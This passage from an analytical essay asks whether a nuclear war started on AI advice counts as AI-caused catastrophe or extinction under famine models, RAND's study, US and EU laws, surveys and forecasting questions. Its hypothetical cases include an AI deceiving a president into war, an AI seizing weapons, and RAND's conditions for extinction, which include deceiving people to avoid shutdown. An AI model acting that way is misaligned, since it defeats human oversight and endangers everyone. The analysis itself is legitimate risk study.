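Two US Senate bills, introduced by Senator Mark Kelly in June 2026, come closer to the problem. Frudd says they aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces and to protect human skills as AI spreads. Skills matter in case 3 because a president can hardly get a second opinion if nobody can make the estimate without AI. But the bills concern the armed forces in general, and Congress had passed neither as of late November.

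The new channel between Washington and Beijing could help with a false alarm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. If one country's AI system reported missiles that its radars couldn't find, a call might establish within minutes whether they were real.

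But somebody first has to recognise that an incident has happened. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu said that one of the real questions was whether the agreement defines an incident. In the blockade, the system would appear to be working normally, so the president would have to call her rival about the forecast and ask whether he was planning to attack, and he would deny it even if he was.

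## Whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction

Everyone dies in all six test cases, but this is an assumption. A war that left survivors would not be an extinction, whoever or whatever started it. The number of people who would survive a real nuclear war depends less on the explosions than on how much food the rest of the world could grow afterwards.

### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear explosions kill people directly through blast, heat and radiation. Explosions near the ground also throw up radioactive debris, some of which falls back within a day as fallout. According to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as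 the explosions.

Most of the environmental damage would come from fires. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how heat from the explosions sets cities alight. Separate fires may then merge into a firestorm, whose rising air carries soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

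In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine by running a climate model with six different amounts of soot. They used the results in models of crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten what was in storage. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, that people ate half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. The table shows four of the six scenarios. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war mainly between Russia and the United States and its allies.

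| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 | Share of world population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

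These calculations use the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so about 1.4 billion people would still have food in the worst scenario. Even if the explosions had killed 360 million of those people, about a billion would be left. That is about 200,000 times the threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

In that scenario, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, at about a tenth of its normal level, and the cold lasts about a decade. The models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, but they also leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, which would ease it. Australia's wheat harvest holds up well in the model, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. For everyone to die, the famine would have to kill people in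 places like these too, including those who controlled the remaining farms.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Other researchers expect a milder nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, contrasts the estimates by Xia and colleagues with work by Reisner and colleagues (2019), who predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely.

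The two predictions can differ greatly because the amount of soot depends on several uncertain quantities multiplied together. These are roughly the amount of material that could burn, the share that does burn, the soot each tonne produces, and the share of that soot that reaches the stratosphere and stays there. If each were half the value used in a model, the total would be a sixteenth of the model's figure. The 150 million tonnes in the worst scenario would become about 9 million, between the two smallest amounts in the table.

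The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not settle the dispute. It found especially large uncertainty about fires, their emissions and how people would respond to the damage. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove. The committee also noted that many earlier studies assumed wars much larger than today's arsenals allow, and that some assumed a country would fire all its weapons, when about half was more likely. Its largest scenario for future research has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the worst scenario that Xia and colleagues modelled.

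These points make extinction less likely, but other effects are uncertain and could make it more likely. The committee noted that damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, and that changes in snow and ice might bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. It excluded fallout from its study.

A newer study by Ranjithkumar and colleagues (2026) models a war on the Russia-Ukraine border. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that, in the simulation, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C on average in the first year, and by as much as 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The disruption lasted about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the Southern Hemisphere, but according to the Russian news site Rambler, the highest total dose in distant countries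 was well below natural background radiation.

The study does little to settle the argument about soot. Rambler reports that the researchers took their figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from calculations for Asia, without estimating how much material could burn in eastern Europe. Critics also objected that such models often ignore that soot particles clump together and fall out with the rain. The study therefore shows what that much soot might do to the climate if it reached the atmosphere, but not whether that much would get there.

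Toon, who worked on the famine estimates with Xia, is more pessimistic than most of the critics. According to the lecture announcement, published estimates of deaths range from none to the whole population of the Earth, and environmental deaths could approach the whole population. A war that killed 99% of humanity would fit that description but leave some 80 million people alive.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

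In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

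The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's three ways in which AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could deliberately put AI into its chain of decisions, as in cases 3 and 5. Propaganda about an enemy or false technical data could deceive leaders into attacking, which covers case 4. An AI system could also gain unauthorised control of the weapons, as in case 6. The researchers wrote that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by any of these means.

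Vermeer's main argument is that even if an AI system could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely still leave survivors. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This argument is about the weapons, so it applies equally to a war that a president starts without AI advice.

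The asteroid comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because a milder disaster could still kill every human. The announcement of Toon's lecture uses the same asteroid as a warning, since physically similar but more extreme changes killed about 75% of known species. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, however, that some researchers think human populations could survive even an impact of that size. Humans can fish, store food and move their farms, options that the dinosaurs did not have.

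Vermeer's "most likely" is also a judgement without a number. It could mean a 60% chance that some people would survive, or 99.9%, so the risk of extinction could be 40% or 0.1%. But he considered the whole global arsenal, which is much more than a real war would probably use, so his conclusion is more convincing for a war like the one in the blockade.

The team found less support for its hypothesis outside nuclear war. The researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, and they judged that industrial production of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. In all three scenarios, they thought extinction plausible only if someone deliberately tried to cause it. The blockade case does not meet that condition, because the president was trying to save as many of her own people as she could.

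The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone at once, because conquerors usually need to kill only enough people to make the others give up. In 1940, for example, the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. Once an AI system was in control, it could kill the survivors over any length of time. The group also quotes RAND's statement that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk" and says it isn't reassured.

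This is a reasonable objection to using the RAND study as evidence that AI in general can't cause extinction, because the study considers only a few methods. But it gives no reason to expect more deaths from the blockade war, since the president's system had no goal of ruling anyone and would probably have had no electricity after the war.

### How survivors might still die out

The survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to rebuild. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance when people most needed a working government. A farming region might escape the bombs but have no diesel for tractors, spare parts for pumps or fertiliser for the next crop.

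Such a collapse need not end in extinction, since Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Under Greaves's definition, whether the war would still be an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of recovery. If a future with recovery has a value of 1 and one without it has a value of 0, a war that leaves a 70% chance of recovery reduces the expected value of humanity's future by 30%, which is below even her lower threshold of 50%. Nobody has good evidence about the chance of recovery, because no industrial civilisation has ever had to rebuild after a worldwide collapse.

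Later disasters could also kill off a weakened population. The RAND researchers warned that survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Natural disasters alone seem unlikely to be enough. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long early humans and their relatives survived, that nature causes human extinction with a probability below 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a 1,000-year recovery, the risk would be roughly 0.1% at most. If survivors of a nuclear war were ten times as vulnerable, it would still be only about 1%. Leftover nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would probably be greater threats to them.

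A later disaster that kills the survivors also makes it harder to say that AI caused the extinction. Suppose a new disease kills the last people forty years after the blockade war. On the but-for view, the AI system is still a cause if a larger, healthier population would have survived the disease. Under the tournament's rule, the AI's involvement came decades too early to count. On Hart and Honoré's account, an unrelated outbreak could count as a coincidence that breaks the chain of causes, although an outbreak caused by the survivors' hunger and lack of medicine probably wouldn't.

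Finally, an AI system could hunt down the survivors itself. The RAND researchers thought AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that could cause it, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and the ability to keep running without human help. Running without human help would be especially hard after a nuclear war, which would destroy much of what AI runs on. The researchers also considered combined attacks. For instance, a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of those it infected if missiles destroyed the remaining population centres.

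An AI system that did this would have escaped human control even if a president had started the war on honest advice. Supporters of the control view would then count the extinction as an AI catastrophe because of what the AI did after the war, rather than because of the advice that led to it.

### Why the death toll can matter more than the cause

On present evidence, a nuclear war that a leader starts on AI advice is much more likely to be a global catastrophe than to cause extinction. Whether it would be even a global catastrophe depends on the size of the war and the amount of soot. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan with 250 small weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, a common threshold for a global catastrophe, but one with 100 would not. If almost no soot reached the stratosphere, the largest war they modeled would kill 360 million people directly,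 only about 5% of the population. If the food trade stopped, about another 5% would not have enough to eat even with normal harvests, which would bring the total close to the threshold.

The choice of threshold can therefore affect an estimate of AI risk more than the choice of causal test. Suppose AI advice has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war this century that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and such a war would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a forecaster counts these wars as AI catastrophes, her estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe from AI rises by 2 percentage points, while her estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

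The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave a 2% chance that AI advice would set off a nuclear war that causes human extinction, must think such a war is either very likely or unusually deadly. If one such war in ten killed everyone, he would have to put the chance of a war at 20%. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament imply about one extinction for every 54 nuclear catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. At that rate, about 1.9%, his 2% would be too high even if the war were certain.

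## What laws, company policies, surveys and forecasting questions count

The blockade war would easily pass the harm thresholds in American state AI laws, which start at about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Whether it counts under those laws depends on what the AI did, who built it and which country's president gave the order. Surveys and forecasting questions set very different thresholds, and many don't define what it means for AI to cause something.

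### California's list of dangerous conduct

In September 2025, California passed a law on "frontier models", the largest general-purpose AI models. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

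- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The causal test is loose, but the list of conduct makes the definition narrow. If an AI system is one of three sources that predict an attack, and any two would have persuaded the president, the war would have started without it. The system therefore isn't a but-for cause, but it has arguably made a material contribution.

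Case 3, in which a leader follows an AI system's recommendation, fits the list badly. The blockade system didn't evade anyone's control, and a person decided what to do after reading its advice. A lawyer might argue that ranking first strikes was expert-level help in "releasing" a nuclear weapon, since armed forces use "release" for permission to fire one. But the clause lists nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones, which suggests that it concerns people who need expert help to make or spread something deadly, and the president's forces already knew how to fire their missiles.

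The system would also have to be a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train and can do a wide range of tasks. The law could cover a commercial model that the defence ministry had connected to its own data, but it would not cover a specialised program for analysing radar and intercepted calls, whatever that program did.

The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment. If the president in the blockade is American and her order is lawful, her war doesn't count. But the exemption isn't certain to apply, because lawyers disagree about whether a president may start a nuclear war without Congress. If she leads another country, the exemption doesn't apply, because "the federal government" means the US government, so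 the same advice from the same Californian model could count as a catastrophic risk.

Case 2, the false alarm, fits the list even less well than case 3, because misreading a sensor is neither a crime nor help with a weapon. Case 4, the deceptive system, probably counts if the system is a frontier model, because a system that lies to a president to cause a war has evaded its user's control. Case 5, the delegated launch, could count as killing without meaningful oversight, though the federal exemption might exclude it if the American government had lawfully delegated the launch. Case 6, the seizure of weapons, would count as an escape from control.

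These verdicts matter mostly before a war, because they affect which risks a developer has to study. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death, but that duty would be no use after an extinction. The more useful duties are to assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the results when releasing a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models. If over-trust in military advice isn't a catastrophic risk, a company that sells a model to a defence ministry doesn't have to study whether officers will rely on it too much.

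### New York's abandoned clause on human decisions

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition as California's law, but an earlier version would have treated the blockade very differently. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which she signed into law in March 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027.

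The 2025 version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a large developer's creation, use, storage or release of a model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. In the text published by the New York State Senate, one of the two ways critical harm could occur was through "the creation or use" of a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. The blockade war involved the use of nuclear weapons, so it would have met this part of the test.

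But the president's order would then have raised a further problem. The New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* contains a clause on harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm resulted from the developer's activities only if it met three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
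3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The blockade war probably meets the first condition, because the recommendation raised the chance of war from 5% to 60%. It could also meet the third. The developer might have designed the model to refuse to rank first strikes, or to show how little evidence supported its forecast.

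The second condition is harder to meet, and whether it is met depends on when one measures the probability. Once the system has recommended a strike, war is more likely than not. But when the company sold the model, the chance of nuclear war might have been 1 in 1,000, which is too low to make war a "probable consequence". A developer could therefore foresee the danger and still escape responsibility because the probability was low. That is an odd result for a law about catastrophes, since most of them are unlikely in any given year.

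The New York clause also differs from Hart and Honoré's account of causation, in which an order breaks the causal chain only if it is informed. Under the clause, the president's ignorance would matter only indirectly, by making her order more predictable. In case 2, a leader who believes missiles are on the way may be very likely to retaliate, but the false alarm itself might still have been improbable when the company sold the model.

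The amendment removed the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two states' definitions identical. It also calls the new standard broad because it dropped the language about substantial factors and probable consequences. The standard is broader on causation, and the amendment lowered the threshold from 100 people to just over 50. But the amendment also replaced the "use" of a nuclear weapon with expert-level help in creating or releasing one. Whether the blockade war counted used to depend on how predictable the president's order was, but now the war probably isn't on the list at all.

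The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also limits the term "frontier developer" to a "person", which it defines as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group. A defence ministry that trained its own model would apparently have none of the developer's duties.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would extend much of this wording to the whole country. The text dated July contains nearly the same definition and the same exemption for lawful federal activity. If Congress passed it in that form, it would also leave out the case of a president who follows bad AI advice.

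### The European Union's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about war. Under *Article 2*, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company carries out the work. A system that served only the command post would therefore be outside the Act in all six test cases. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion partly because the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states, and partly because defence policy comes under public international law.

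The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the ministry uses the same general-purpose model as millions of office workers, the exclusion covers the ministry's system but presumably not the model's developer, who also sells the model to everyone else. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security, which the Act leaves out, is also hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers.

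The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that helps them comply, quotes the Act's definition of this as a risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Human extinction would have a significant impact on the market, but the risk of a nuclear war started on AI advice may not be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. An old image classifier could also cause a false alarm, and a president could put too much trust in a simple statistical forecast.

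Signatories of the code must always assess four specified risks:

- Nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological risk comes from "enabling" attacks or accidents. The blockade system prompted an attack that the president could already have ordered, so "enabling" doesn't describe its part very well.
- Loss of control applies to case 4 but not case 3, because the president could still have switched her system off.
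- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computers. It doesn't apply to any of the six cases, unless an AI system hacked its way to the weapons in case 6.
- Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. The targets can be whole populations or people who make momentous decisions, such as a president deciding whether to launch, so this category describes case 4 almost exactly.

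Case 3 seems to be excluded, because an honest mistake is not a strategic distortion. But the code's glossary defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", and evading oversight is only one of its examples. A system that overestimated the chance of an attack in every crisis because of skewed training data would do this without having any aim. Read literally, that definition might cover the system's behaviour, although it still would not count as harmful manipulation, which must be "strategic".

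Over-trust does appear elsewhere in the code as a possible source of risk. The code's long list of such sources includes unreliable performance, the level of human oversight, and using a model for applications that don't match its capabilities. A developer who knew that armed forces were using its model to forecast attacks would have good reason to examine all of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers are also expected to identify systemic risks beyond the four. The code therefore comes closer to covering case 3 than the American laws do, but only if the developer decides to include it among those risks.

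### Company policies

These rules partly determine what AI companies' safety policies cover. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk as California defines it, and a company that signs the EU code must also assess the four specified risks. A company could add governments' over-reliance on AI, but neither the California law nor the EU code clearly requires it.

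In 2025, the policies of three leading companies focused on what a model might help people do or might do by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and an earlier edition had also tracked persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered similar dangers, as well as harmful manipulation, meaning misusing a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

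None of these categories covered wrong advice to a government that had asked for it. Harmful manipulation came closest. It might have covered a hostile state using a model to frighten a president into war, but the ministry in the blockade wasn't trying to manipulate its own president.

Such policies are poorly suited to over-trust because they mostly work by capability thresholds, with a company adding safeguards once a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The danger from over-trust depends just as much on the people who use the model, and it needn't grow with the model's abilities. A weaker model makes more mistakes, so a president who believes it may be in more danger than one with a better model. A company could test for over-trust by measuring how often trained officers accept a model's false forecasts, but testing the model alone would not detect it.

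### Surveys and the statement on extinction

The best-known public warning about AI and extinction is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement doesn't define "from AI". Because it lists nuclear war as another risk, a reader could conclude that the blockade war counts as nuclear war rather than as a risk from AI. But someone who held the but-for view could also have signed it. The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about the details could support it, which makes it poor evidence of what any of them would count.

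The statement did change at least one estimate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that one forecaster lowered their probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that culminated in the statement. The forecaster thought this made people more likely to coordinate to slow or stop the research.

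AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers several times about the same danger. In its 2023 survey, respondents gave a probability for "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a future in which people survived but permanently lost power would also count. One version of the question covered future AI advances causing this outcome, another covered human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it, and a third covered future AI advances causing it within the next hundred years.

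On a natural reading, the blockade war counts under the first version because AI advances helped cause it. It probably doesn't count under the second, because the president's system was under control. Case 4, the deliberate deception, counts under both. Everything that counts under the second version should also count under the first, so the second probability should be no higher than the first.

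The answers went the other way, with a median of 5% for AI advances and 10% for inability to control AI. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that the 2,778 respondents received the different versions at random, and about a quarter saw the one with the hundred-year limit, which also had a median of 5%. So no individual had to be inconsistent, but it is hard to see how both medians could be right about the same population. Perhaps naming a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

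Subtracting the median answer about lost control from the median answer about AI advances in general doesn't give a usable estimate of the risk from wars like the blockade, because the result is minus 5%. Grace concludes only that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Every respondent was also asked about "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, with extinction only as an example, and the median was again 5%. The respondents apparently gave a general sense of how dangerous AI is rather than a careful answer to each question, which is a reason not to read too much into the wording. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a researcher who declined to take part, doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

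In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of researchers who work on language software, about a third agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result is often misreported, sometimes as a prediction that AI would cause a nuclear-scale disaster. A person can find something plausible and still think it very unlikely, so the result doesn't show what probability the median researcher would give. The statement mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of severity. It also referred to decisions made by AI, which describes a delegated launch better than a recommendation that a president chose to follow.

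### Forecasting questions on "failure" and "rogue" AI

A forecasting question has to be more precise than survey questions usually are, because somebody must be able to apply its rule later. Even so, small differences in wording can determine whether the blockade case counts.

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on the forecasting website Metaculus includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". By November 2025, 410 forecasters had contributed to a community forecast of 28%, with a displayed range of 13% to 54%.

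A false alarm is a failure in the ordinary sense, and so is a system deceiving its users, since its developers presumably wanted honest advice. The case where the president follows the system's recommendation is harder to classify. If the system misread lorries as fuel tankers, it failed. But if the president's staff told it to minimise their own country's deaths and it correctly ranked a first strike as the best option, it did what they asked. The failure was in the request, and it is unclear whether that would count as an AI failure.

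Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market with a much narrower rule. The market, *will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is "merely a tool or assistant", and gives war as an example. This rules out case 3 and probably case 2, because in both a leader gave the order with the AI's help. In case 4 the AI was more than an assistant, because it was deceiving the leader for its own purpose.

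The same market also requires the AI's actions to be unexpected, and it excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk but ignored it. If engineers warned a ministry that its system might be lying and the ministry installed it anyway, the resulting war would not count, even if the system had planned it from the start. More warnings about rogue AI would therefore make any disaster that followed less likely to qualify. The market's prices implied a 78% chance of a qualifying disaster before 2100, but people had bet so little that the figure is almost meaningless.

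The Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an incident only if it is a direct consequence of an AI's "decisions, actions or output" and would not have happened without the AI. The threshold is $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. AI used only as a tool or research assistant doesn't count.

That seems to exclude the blockade system, but the market's own examples suggest it would count. They include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves and a building that collapses because of an AI's design. In both, someone had to act on the AI's output before anyone died, by believing the chatbot or approving the design. A system that convinces a president to start a war is much more like these examples than like a research assistant who looks things up. The market's creator would have to decide, and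 could reasonably rule either way.

Whether case 2 counts depends partly on the software. The market excludes simple models with a narrow purpose, such as speech recognition. A small program trained only to recognise missiles on radar might fall under that exclusion, while a large general-purpose model that made the same mistake would not.

### Splitting extinction by intent

Rosenberg and colleagues' study is the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI. Its main question concerned existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and also a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. An appendix divides extinction by who, if anyone, intended it. The table shows the median probabilities that each group of 11 people gave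 for four outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.50% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| The population falls below half its 2023 level because of powerful AI or its use, without extinction | 5% | 1% |

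The blockade war fits the third row rather than the first, because the president wanted to save her own people and nobody meant to cause extinction. (Critch and Tsimerman, who transfer a killer's intent to the bystanders, would disagree.) Case 2 also fits the third row. Case 4 goes in the second row if the AI system aimed to kill everyone, and in the third if it aimed to start a war for some other reason and extinction was a side effect.

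The three medians for extinction in the worried group add up to 15.5%, and unintended extinction makes up about a fifth of that, though the share is approximate because medians don't have to add up. Unintended extinction would include wars started on bad advice, but the study doesn't show how much of it they account for. The question's examples were failures of critical infrastructure and profit-seeking AI systems that release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide, so forecasters may not have considered war.

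The blockade war might also not count because the AI system involved could be far less capable than "powerful AI", which in this study means AI that does better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Forecasters also had to assume that nothing other than AI caused extinction. Someone who thought of the blockade as a nuclear war would therefore have excluded it before giving any of these answers, while another forecaster could have counted it as an unintended AI extinction.

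A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the last row of the table, a fall of more than half in the population, may be more relevant to a real one. The two groups' medians for that outcome differed by a factor of five, compared with about 800 for an extinction that AI intended. The sceptics thought such a fall about 17 times as likely as the three kinds of extinction put together. A debate about AI risk can therefore look like a clash of worldviews or an ordinary disagreement about numbers, depending on which outcome people discuss.

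The study's question about earlier disasters used a different causal rule. It covered damaging events before 2030 that might serve as warnings. AI would count as the cause of an event if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that the event would not have passed the threshold without developments in AI since 2022. The organisers gave AI drones in the war in Ukraine as an example that wouldn't count, because similar violence "could plausibly have happened" without them.

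The drone example is stricter than the rule. The president in the blockade scenario *would* not have attacked without the forecast, so the war meets the rule if the system relied on AI developed since 2022. But a president *could* plausibly start a nuclear war without AI, as people have feared since the 1950s. A panel member who reasoned from the drone example might reject the blockade scenario for that reason, and rejection by only a fifth of the panel would keep it from counting.

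The forecasters also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that decides the future. The medians were 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether this would include a world where people defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. The question's wording leaves this unclear. If every government followed its AI system's advice on war and peace, people would still hold all the formal power, and forecasters could disagree about whether AI had displaced them.

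### What the definitions do to quoted probabilities

The table shows whether each definition would likely cover the false alarm (case 2), the followed recommendation (case 3) and deliberate deception (case 4), assuming that the definition includes the type of AI system involved and that no exemption for governments applies. "Unclear" means that the wording supports either answer.

| Definition | Link to AI required | Threshold | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
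|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Material contribution through listed conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No | Probably not | Probably |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Causes or materially enables the harm; extra test for human acts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU code's specified risks | Enabling attacks or accidents, loss of control, or manipulation | Significant impact on the EU market | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
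| 2023 statement | "From AI", undefined | Extinction | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| AI Impacts, AI advances | AI advances cause the outcome | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| AI Impacts, inability to control AI | Human inability to control AI causes the outcome | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| 2022 survey of language researchers | Decisions made by AI | As bad as all-out nuclear war | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
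| Metaculus | AI failure-mode | Global catastrophe | Probably | Depends on the error | Probably |
| Manifold, rogue AI | Unexpected AI action; AI more than a tool | 1 million deaths | Probably not | No | Yes, unless operators ignored the risk |
| Manifold, $1 billion incident | Direct but-for consequence; AI more than a tool | $1 billion or 100 deaths | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, extinction by intent | Powerful AI causes extinction | Extinction | Probably, as unintended | Probably, as unintended | Yes |

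The definitions are mostly consistent on case 4 but differ on case 3. Quoted probabilities differ partly for this reason, and partly because the questions have different thresholds and some are conditional on a disaster happening.

Suppose a forecaster believes that, this century, there is a 3% chance that AI escapes human control and kills everyone, a 2% chance that a nuclear war started on honest but mistaken AI advice kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 5% chance of some other catastrophe on that scale unrelated to AI. She also believes that one in a hundred such nuclear wars would kill everyone. If at most one of these events can happen, she should give the following answers.

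| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI that has escaped control cause extinction? | 3% |
| Will AI cause extinction in any way, including by bad advice? | 3.02% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity? | 5% |
| If such a catastrophe happens, will it be due to AI that has escaped control? | 30% |
| If such a catastrophe happens, will it be due to AI in any way? | 50% |

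Her beliefs are the same in every row, but a journalist could truthfully report her estimate of the risk from AI as 3% or 50%. Counting the wars adds 20 percentage points to her conditional answer but only 0.02 points to her answer about extinction.

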